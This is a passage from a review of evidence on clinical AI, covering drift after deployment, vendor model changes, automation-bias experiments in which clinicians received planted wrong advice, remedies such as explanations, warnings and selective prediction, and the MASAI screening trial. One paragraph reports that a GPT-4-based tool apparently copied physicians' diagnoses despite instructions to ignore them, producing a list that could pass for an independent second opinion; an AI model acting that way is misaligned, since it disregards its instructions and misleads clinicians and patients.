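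These results call for caution. The study simulated deployment using past records, so staff did not act on the predictions. Several of its authors worked for Dedalus, a company that sells health software. Differences that were not statistically significant may still be real, especially for sepsis, which occurred in only about 2% of cases. The test also covered three or four years, whereas the Veterans Affairs study, which found that calibration for kidney injury drifted, covered nine.

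It is hard to tell from published studies how often deployed models drift. Hospitals that find a decline may be more likely to publish than those that find none, which would make drift look more common than it is. Vendors and hospitals may also prefer not to disclose failures, which would make it look less common. All four systems that Kopanitsa followed declined, but they were at one organisation and are too few to give a rate for hospitals in general.

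Some recorded drift may also come from a tool's success, because when staff act on an alert and prevent the predicted event, the alert looks false in the records. This can't have happened in the Veterans Affairs study, where the researchers built the models after the patients had been treated. It could have happened in Kopanitsa's study if ward teams treated the patients on system A's list early and kept them out of intensive care.

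The study doesn't model this effect, but the reported rate of transfer to intensive care, 8.7% to 9.1%, suggests that it was small. If that range covers the whole period, the system can't have prevented a large share of transfers unless patients were becoming sicker at the same time. Kopanitsa also cites a 2026 paper by Day and colleagues about an algorithm in clinical use whose success made it harder to retrain.

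### When the vendor changes the model

In all of these cases, the model stayed the same while the patients or the data changed. The model can also change, when a vendor replaces the version in use. The new version can be better, as with the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, but earlier test results may not apply to it.

This is a particular concern with language models, which many hospitals access through a vendor's servers. Noori and colleagues count at least 377 US health systems and providers that had tried or adopted generative AI tools by May 2025. Neither their pilots nor Kopanitsa's study measured what happens when a vendor changes the model version.

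The nearest evidence comes from the MedLog pilot at a university health system in San Diego. The health system used Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, to answer questions about patients' notes for a quality report on sepsis care. Over three months, the researchers saw no evidence of data shift. But the health system ran its own copy of the model, so no vendor could change it without the hospital's knowledge. Other hospitals therefore can't use this result to predict how a model that a vendor updates will behave. The pilot does show that a hospital can host a fixed copy, at least of a small model.

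The San Diego pilot also measured how much a language model's answers vary when nothing has changed. The software ran each question through Llama seven times on the same section of notes. On average, 95.4% of pairs of answers agreed, but only 86.4% did for questions about whether the notes described an infection. If a hospital ran such a question once before an update and once after it, the answers would differ in about one case in seven even if the update had changed nothing. To detect a real change, the hospital would have to run the same notes through both versions several times and see whether the answers disagreed more often than that. It would also need to check the answers for accuracy, because a model can be consistently wrong.

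MedLog's model field would let a hospital match a change in a model's answers to a change of version. Noori and colleagues also suggest keeping more detailed records for a while after a major update. Both depend on the vendor telling the hospital which version is running and when it changes.

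## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice

When a tool gives wrong advice, the patient may still be safe if the clinician notices the error. Researchers measure how often clinicians notice by asking them to judge cases with automated advice, some of which is wrong. The cases are usually stored images or vignettes (short descriptions of a patient), so the researchers know the right answer and no patient is harmed.

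The measured harm of wrong advice depends on whether the experiment compares it with no advice or with correct advice. Suppose that doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly on their own, 85% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 20 percentage points compared with no advice and by 35 compared with correct advice. The larger figure includes the 15 points that correct advice adds.

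In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), emergency doctors looked for collapsed lungs on X-rays with AI output that was always correct, so the experiment couldn't measure automation bias, as the paper acknowledges. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) counts a trainee's answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, so its count includes trainees who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

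Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to Sánchez. *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulator study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people deciding alone. A second clinician who sees the same advice may therefore be a weaker safeguard than one who hasn't seen it.

In 2012, Goddard and colleagues reviewed research on automation bias in healthcare and other fields, including what makes it more or less likely. Their review predates the neural networks and language models that hospitals now use.

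### A simulated tool for reading mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of a simulated AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The system's interface appeared to analyse each image and displayed a suggested category with a heatmap, a coloured overlay.

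The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. The results in the table come from the study, and the group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal.

| Experience | Radiologists | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
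|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, inexperienced radiologists correctly classified two or three of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, while very experienced radiologists correctly classified five or six. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to unnecessary tests.

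The 60-point fall among inexperienced radiologists includes any gain from correct advice as well as the harm from wrong advice. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not tested the radiologists without AI. If inexperienced radiologists would have classified 75% correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 55 points and correct ones raised it by 5. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, the wrong suggestions did less harm.

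The effect could be larger or smaller with a real tool than in the simulation. The experimenters could attach a wrong category to any mammogram, even one that real software would easily get right, whereas real software fails on particular images. Radiologists may catch some of those errors at a glance, but others may occur on images that radiologists also find hard.

Sánchez points out that the 30% error rate is also far above that of tools in clinical use. The higher rate lowers average accuracy but doesn't directly affect the 19.8%, which counts only mammograms with wrong suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists would average 62% with a tool wrong in 30% of cases and 77% with one wrong in 5%, if they responded to each suggestion in the same way. They might not, because a rare error by a usually reliable tool could mislead a larger share of radiologists than the errors in this experiment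 did.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that included the missing comparison. Nine readers looked for bulging arteries on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Both experiments suggest that experience helps, but their results differ on whether experience can eliminate the bias, and each had only a handful of very experienced readers.

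The problem may also not be specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy suffered to a similar extent under either label.

### Language-model advice for doctors trained in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to write prompts and how to evaluate a language model's answers critically.

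Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could consult ordinary references and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive the original recommendations and 22 to receive a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The preprint gives these results:

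| | Original advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had error-free advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss in reasoning score on the other three was about twice as large, or 28 points, even though the doctors were free to ignore the advice.

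The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped doctors resist the AI's errors. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors who received the flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

The model's age matters little here because the researchers introduced the errors themselves. But a model's own mistakes may be more or less convincing than deliberate ones.

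### When patients' outcomes contradict the advice

In these experiments, the clinicians did not learn during the test whether a suggestion was right. In practice, doctors often learn what happened to a patient, so we might expect them to notice when a tool is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether they do in two online experiments with 223 doctors.

Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was wrong, because the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and did not work in either group in the second experiment. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness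 in each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1 (105 doctors) | Experiment 2 (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
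| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, these treatment rates imply that about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with about 14 of the other 30. The whole difference arose because doctors gave the second group the drug less often, although it worked equally well in both groups. This difference made the classification look right. To discover the error, a doctor had to compare recovery among treated patients alone, which was the same in both groups.

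The evidence was easier to interpret in the second experiment. The average doctor left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover. Doctors still rated the useless drug as moderately effective, and as more effective in patients the AI had labeled highly sensitive.

Some of this deference may have been reasonable, since the doctors had no other information about the disease and the instructions didn't say whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate sensible deference from bias. The experiments also had no group without AI labels, and people tend to credit a treatment when most patients recover. That tendency could explain why doctors rated a useless drug above zero, but not the 20-point difference between two groups that differed only in their label.

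### When advice improves decisions

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used a real AI model for finding fractures and other abnormalities on X-rays of the arm and hand. The model had performed well on images from the same collection as its training data, but it was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from an Australian hospital.

The participants were 40 radiographers and 54 radiography students, most of them in the UK or Ireland. In the survey, each participant judged three randomly assigned examinations, first from the images alone, then with a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's yes-or-no diagnosis and its stated confidence.

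After participants had received all the AI feedback, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points (from 49.2% to 62.6%) when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points (from 62.3% to 57.5%) when it was wrong. Only the gain was statistically significant. With wrong feedback, accuracy fell by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 points among qualified radiographers.

Participants working alone did better on the examinations that the AI got wrong than on those it got right. People and software therefore tended to fail on different images, which is when advice can help most. But accuracy without AI was close to a coin toss, and 43% of participants used a mobile phone. People that unsure have a lot to gain from correct feedback, so it would probably add less in a properly equipped reading room.

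Doctors have also improved with advice from a language model. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions and could change each answer after seeing advice from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman.

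Goh and colleagues randomized which patient appeared in the video but gave every physician advice, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second chance to answer. The physicians also had to read the heart tracing themselves, while GPT-4 received a written description of the abnormality. The researchers think this made little difference.

The benefit also depended on the model's version. Only 12% of the physicians initially answered the first question correctly by choosing to send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% chose a stress test within two to three days. When the researchers repeated the prompt in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended that stress test too, which would have confirmed the physicians' most common mistake.

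An earlier trial by Goh's group, which Sánchez reviews, found no clear benefit from giving physicians GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% on diagnostic vignettes, compared with 74% for those with ordinary references only (95% CI for the adjusted difference −4 to 8 points). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians using it may have scored lower because they prompted it badly or dismissed good suggestions, but the trial didn't test either explanation.

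In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors who examined images of the oesophagus for early cancerous changes disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases. A hospital that only teaches its staff to distrust AI could lose much of its benefit.

### How the error rate changes the balance

If a tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases, its average effect on accuracy is:

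Average change = (1 − *e*) × gain from correct advice − *e* × loss from wrong advice

In the radiography study, *e* was 9/21, or 43%, so the AI was little better than a coin toss. The average change was still a gain of about 5.6 points (0.57 × 13.4 − 0.43 × 4.8).

Assuming the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment would have been 75% accurate without AI, correct AI suggestions raised their accuracy by 4.7 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 55.2.

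| Share of advice that is wrong | Average change, radiography study | Average change, inexperienced radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +12.5 points | +1.7 points |
| 10% | +11.6 points | −1.3 points |
| 30% | +7.9 points | −13.3 points |

For these radiologists, the tool stops helping when about 8% of its suggestions are wrong. For the very experienced group, with the same assumed accuracy of 75%, it stops helping at about 20%. If a tool's error rate drifts from 5% to 10%, it could therefore go from helping junior staff to harming them while still helping senior colleagues.

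This calculation counts every mistake equally, unlike the net benefit measure in the first section, which weights errors by the harm they do. If making a correct decision wrong did five times as much harm in the radiography study as correcting a wrong one did good, the 5.6-point gain would become a loss of about 2.6 points. The gain and loss may also change with the error rate, because people can lose trust in a tool that often fails. Average trust in that study fell by 0.7 on a five-point scale after only three examinations.

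### Cancers that the software does not mark

Most of these experiments study commission errors. To study omission errors, researchers need cases in which the software should have raised an alert but didn't. Many such cases come from mammography, because hospitals have used computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks suspicious features, since long before the current generation of AI.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers 60 sets of mammograms with CAD output. Half the sets showed cancer, and the CAD output was wrong for half of those cancers. Another 19 readers saw the same mammograms without CAD. The readers with CAD found a smaller share of the cancers, and the difference was largest for cancers that the software failed to mark correctly. The two groups were different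 people, so some of the gap could reflect differences in skill.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested 10 British screening readers twice, six weeks apart, first without AI and then with Lunit, a commercial product. The 60 cases included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The readers' median sensitivity for those cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these cases when using AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

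When the AI falsely marked healthy women's mammograms, readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, the opposite of what we would expect from automation bias. The AI displayed a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and marked anything that scored at least 10, so a low score may have reassured readers. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an AuntMinnie article, shows a normal mammogram on which the highest score was 35. Six of the 10 readers wrongly marked something for recall without AI, and two did with it.

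The lower sensitivity and higher specificity could also have occurred because readers were generally less willing to recall women in the second round, even if nobody treated a missing mark as a sign of health. A general reluctance to recall would also lower sensitivity on the cancers that the AI did mark, so measuring that would help to separate the two explanations.

Whether a tool helps readers find more cancers overall depends on how many it marks. Suppose marks raise readers' sensitivity by 20 percentage points and missing marks lower it by 32, as in Taib and colleagues' test. Among 100 cancers, a tool that marks 80 would help readers find 16 more and make them miss about 6 more, a net gain of about 10. A tool that marks only 50 would cause a net loss of 6.

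Averages can hide these opposing effects. AuntMinnieEurope reports that a standard analysis of an earlier British evaluation found no net effect of CAD. Alberdi's group reanalysed the data and found that CAD either helped or did harm, depending on the reader's sensitivity and the difficulty of the case.

### What vignettes leave out

Clinicians in an experiment know that their mistakes won't harm patients, so they may take less care than they would at work. *Do as AI say*, an online experiment with eight chest X-ray cases, acknowledges that a web-based test can't fully capture the risk in a real decision. Participants may also take more care if they are being watched, as they were in Goh and colleagues' study, where a researcher observed them by video.

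Radiologists read mammograms differently when they expect more cancers, so their results in an experiment can differ greatly from those in routine work. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) took mammograms that had already been assessed in routine screening, where fewer than one in 100 women have cancer, and gave them to other radiologists in a test where half of the women had it. Sensitivity was 61% in the original screening and 81% in the test without AI, where the radiologists also raised more false alarms.

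Software errors are also much rarer in practice. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer and the software misses a fifth of the cancers, a radiologist will encounter a missed cancer about once in 830 mammograms. In Taib and colleagues' test, radiologists encountered one in about every four mammograms. Such a test can't show how carefully a radiologist will look at an unmarked image after seeing hundreds that the software was right not to mark.

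Qazi and colleagues gave doctors an average of 12.5 minutes per vignette, without interruptions from other patients. Decisions in a busy emergency department are more urgent, so wrong advice might have a larger effect there. But a doctor there can also examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, any of which might expose the mistake.

Few of these experiments lasted long enough for clinicians to learn how a tool tends to behave. A radiologist who has used the same software for three years may know which marks to ignore, or may have stopped checking the areas it leaves unmarked. Long use might also erode the radiologist's own skill, which before-and-after studies could test. Researchers such as Jabbour and colleagues have tested ways to reduce automation bias, but brief experiments can't show how well these remedies work for clinicians who have used a tool for years.

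*Black Box Warning* cites a study of real patients whose electrocardiograms a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases and prescribed unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting in 10%. That acceptance rate is far lower than in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, but the tasks differ too much to show whether real stakes made the clinicians more careful.

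## Experiments on reducing automation bias

Clinicians who trusted software less would follow fewer wrong suggestions, but they would also reject more correct ones. For example, a tool might be right in 90 of 100 cases, and clinicians might follow 90% of its correct suggestions and 60% of its wrong ones. If a warning lowered both rates by 20 percentage points, they would reject 2 more wrong suggestions and 18 more correct ones. If they are right 70% of the time on their own, they would get about five of those 18 cases wrong, so the warning would cause about five mistakes and prevent at most two.

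A useful remedy therefore has to lower reliance mainly where the advice is wrong. Jackson, Brown and colleagues call this "appropriate trust" in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), and recommend that researchers aim for it rather than for more trust overall. Their review covers 45 studies from 2013 to 2025, each with at least 30 clinicians. Only 13 of the studies analysed correct and incorrect advice separately, so the rest can't show whether clinicians relied on the software more when it was right.

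### Explanations

In theory, clinicians who can see the basis for a model's answer can discard the answer if that basis is irrelevant. The FDA has asked developers to make the logic of their models as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in 2023 with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some vignettes included ratings from a reasonably accurate AI model, and others included ratings from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

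The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see explanations and 231 to see none, The Hospitalist reported. The explanations were heatmaps on the chest X-ray. When the biased model predicted pneumonia from age, the heatmap highlighted features such as low bone density, which should have made clinicians suspicious. Without AI, 73% of diagnoses were correct.

| | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
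|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 76% (+2.9 points) | 77% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased model | 62% (−11.3 points) | 64% (−9.1 points) |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points clinicians lost when using the biased model, and Healthcare Dive reports that this difference was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not how they influenced it. A clinician who sees a highlighted rib may assume that the software detected something there.

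Heatmaps also made little difference in another experiment. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when a heatmap also showed which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

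Language models can explain their answers in words, which may be easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with images. One group worked without AI, and the other three received GPT-4's advice in different formats, including any errors it made. The ranges in the table depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

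| Format of the advice | Change in accuracy from no AI (95% CI) | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

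Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists notice the model's errors. The table supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. They gained mostly because they followed correct advice more often, and partly because GPT-4 was right in 16 cases with step-by-step reasoning and 15 without it.

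The list of five did worst, perhaps because it looked complete and discouraged radiologists from thinking of anything else. The figures for wrong diagnoses are imprecise because each format had only four to seven such cases. They also include radiologists who would have made the same mistake alone.

Jackson and colleagues' review included 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Hospitals therefore shouldn't count on explanations to protect patients from a faulty model, although a good explanation may persuade staff to accept correct advice.

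### Warnings and training

Warnings are easy to add and might prompt users to check advice they would otherwise accept. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested them in three experiments. Participants judged whether tissue images showed an invented disease, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI helped with the first 60 images but made systematic errors, which were false positives for some participants and false negatives for others. Participants then classified 25 images alone, which showed whether they had picked up the AI's bias.

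In the first experiment, the researchers told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told another that it was right 80% of the time, and gave a third no information. The two statements are equivalent, but people told about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and later repeated the AI's bias less than people told about its accuracy. In the second experiment, a general warning about possible errors and biases also reduced the bias that people acquired. In the third experiment, however, people who received a warning along with the AI's help still made more errors than people who had no help.

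The 175 participants in the first experiment were university students with an average age of 18.5. The researchers invented the disease so that prior knowledge wouldn't affect the results, whereas a radiologist can check a suggestion against years of experience. People can do this kind of task well on their own, so those who ignored the AI lost little. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how much good advice clinicians would reject because of a warning.

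Telling users how accurate a tool is can raise or lower their trust in it. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians trusted an AI more after seeing its performance figures. Vicente and Matute cite research by Kim and Song on a non-medical task, in which people accepted less advice after learning either the AI's accuracy or its error rate. The effect probably depends on what people expected. An accuracy of 80% would disappoint someone who assumed the software was nearly always right, but reassure someone who expected a lower figure.

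There is little evidence so far that training reduces automation bias. In the 2025 trial in Pakistan, flawed advice lowered doctors' scores even though they had been trained in AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger than the average. In Jackson and colleagues' review, educational interventions did not change clinicians' trust in AI, and studies of clinicians' knowledge of AI found that it either had no effect on performance or harmed it.

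### A rating for each piece of advice

A general warning applies equally to good and bad advice, whereas a rating of each answer could direct a doctor's attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who also ran the trial in Pakistan, tested this idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to work through six vignettes with or without behavioural prompts. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

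The first part of the prompts gave physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, to set a realistic starting expectation. The second part showed a rating of the recommendation for the current case, as a number and a traffic-light colour. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with the prompts scored 7.6 points higher than those without them (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

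In the earlier trial, errors in three of six cases lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points. The prompts may therefore recover roughly half of that loss, although the physicians and the version of ChatGPT differed between the trials.

The 7.6-point gain averages cases with sound advice and cases with flawed advice, so it doesn't show whether the prompts led physicians to reject correct recommendations. If the prompts had no effect on the three sound cases, they raised scores on the three flawed ones by about 15 points; if they lowered scores on the sound cases by 5 points, the gain on the flawed ones was about 20. In practice, flawed advice would usually be much rarer than one case in two. If it occurred in 10% of cases, the prompts in the second scenario would lower the average score by 2.5 points (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5).

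The trial also can't separate the effects of the two parts of the prompt. The case ratings are more likely to have helped, because a benchmark score is the same for every case. But the ratings depend on the other models detecting the error, and they may detect an error that researchers insert on purpose more easily than one that several language models would make themselves.

### Showing uncertainty and withholding advice

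A tool can also display an estimate of certainty with each answer. If these estimates are well calibrated, clinicians can rely on high-certainty answers and check low-certainty ones. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that tested this. In one, displaying certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but their performance fell when the displayed certainty was high, possibly because they stopped checking. In the other, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI's certainty was low.

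A stricter version is selective prediction, in which the software hides answers likely to be wrong and leaves the clinician to decide alone. Researchers have mostly evaluated it in simulations, assuming that clinicians who receive no answer will decide as they would without any software. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

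In one experiment, 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, first in three cases without AI and then in six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to use a version that replaced potentially harmful predictions with the message "the model defers to you". Of the conditions on which the AI was likely to mislead them, clinicians treated 62% correctly without AI and 50% when they saw all its predictions. Hiding the potentially harmful predictions recovered part of this loss.

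But clinicians who saw the message left significantly more patients who needed treatment untreated than clinicians working without AI. The increase was greatest among those who had never used AI in their practice. Clinicians shown the message may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, much as readers seem to do with unmarked mammograms. If so, the instructions did not prevent it, even though everyone in this group had to confirm before continuing that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition".

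This is a serious drawback because, as Jabbour and colleagues point out, undertreatment of acute respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreatment. The experiment also tested selective prediction under unusually favorable conditions. The researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. Software in clinical use would have to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it would show some wrong ones and hide more correct ones.

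### Judging the case before seeing the advice

A doctor who sees the software's answer first may anchor on it, using it as the starting point for their own thinking. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the answer should prevent this. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 US physicians and up to six vignettes each.

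In one experiment, researchers gave a version of GPT-4 custom instructions to compare its diagnoses with the physician's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and comment on each one. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary references, and could revise their answers after seeing the AI's.

Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they made their own judgment first and 85% when they saw the AI's output first. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% CI −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the AI's output first did significantly better, by 8.9% (95% CI 1.1 to 16).

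These results seem to favour showing the advice first, but they provide little evidence about automation bias. The researchers did not plant any errors in the advice, and the AI alone scored close to 90%, so physicians who simply deferred to it would usually have done well. To learn whether making a judgement before seeing the advice protects patients, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with advice that is sometimes clearly wrong.

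Judging first does have the advantage of recording what the physician thought without the AI. Without that record, a hospital can't count the cases in which the AI made a decision worse. In the group that judged first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after physicians saw the AI's analysis and fell in 8%. But these physicians also took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half after the researchers excluded those who hadn't followed the instructions.

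The AI in the experiment also apparently copied physicians' diagnoses, despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. A physician could mistake such a list for an independent second opinion. A simple fix would be to give the model only the case and keep its answer hidden until the physician has finished.

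### Differences between clinicians

Researchers studied clinicians' expertise more often than any other factor, in 34 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed. AI helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six, and helped experts more in two. In two studies, experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

In two studies, clinicians who had a negative view of AI before using the tool agreed with its recommendations less often, but no study in the review measured whether such attitudes made decisions better or worse. A warning that suits an overconfident junior doctor could make a sceptical consultant ignore the tool altogether, so a hospital may not want to give everyone the same warning.

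### Remedies in real care

Of the 45 studies, 26 were surveys, 17 were laboratory simulations and only two took place in real clinical settings. Explanations have been tried most widely, and the studies rated most reliable in the systematic review of imaging explanations include prospective deployments. The experiments described here on warnings, case ratings, withheld predictions and reading order all used vignettes or invented patients.

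A remedy that works for an hour may also become less effective over months of use. Staff could start to ignore a warning that appears on every screen, as they do with other frequent alerts, or they could look only at the colour of a traffic-light indicator.

Clinicians can also rely on AI too little. Jackson and colleagues cite deployments in which clinicians rejected AI advice that conflicted with their first judgment, so the software made no difference to patients' outcomes. A general warning against over-relying on AI would make this problem worse.

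## Trials and before-and-after studies in patient care

A trial in patient care compares patients' results under the old way of working with their results under the new one, so it measures the combined effect of the tool, the clinicians and the workflow. A vignette experiment ends when a clinician has seen a piece of advice and given an answer, so it leaves out much of what happens in a hospital, where the clinician may never open the software, a colleague may catch the mistake, or a biopsy may reveal a false alarm. If results don't improve, the trial alone often can't show whether the software was wrong, staff ignored it or the treatment it prompted didn't work.

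In a randomized trial, researchers randomly choose which patients or clinicians get the tool. Other changes during the trial, such as in staffing or season, affect both groups alike, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the tool and whatever the hospital introduced along with it.

A before-and-after study compares two periods, so its result includes the effects of everything else that changed between them. Suppose that 20% of a hospital's sepsis patients die, and that better staffing is lowering the figure by one point a year. If the hospital installs an alert and finds a year later that 18% die, the whole two-point drop would look like the alert's effect, although staffing caused half of it. Fosset and colleagues see the same weakness in hospitals that only track outcomes after installing a tool. Without a comparison group, these hospitals can tell whether good results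 last but not whether the tool caused them.

Fosset and colleagues also argue that conventional trials are poorly suited to AI because they take years, and the model may be out of date by the time they finish.

### The MASAI mammography trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, randomized 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, a product called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or higher.

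The MASAI trial compared AI and usually one radiologist with two radiologists and no AI. It didn't test the same software in a hospital that kept two radiologists for every woman.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the results on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

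| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
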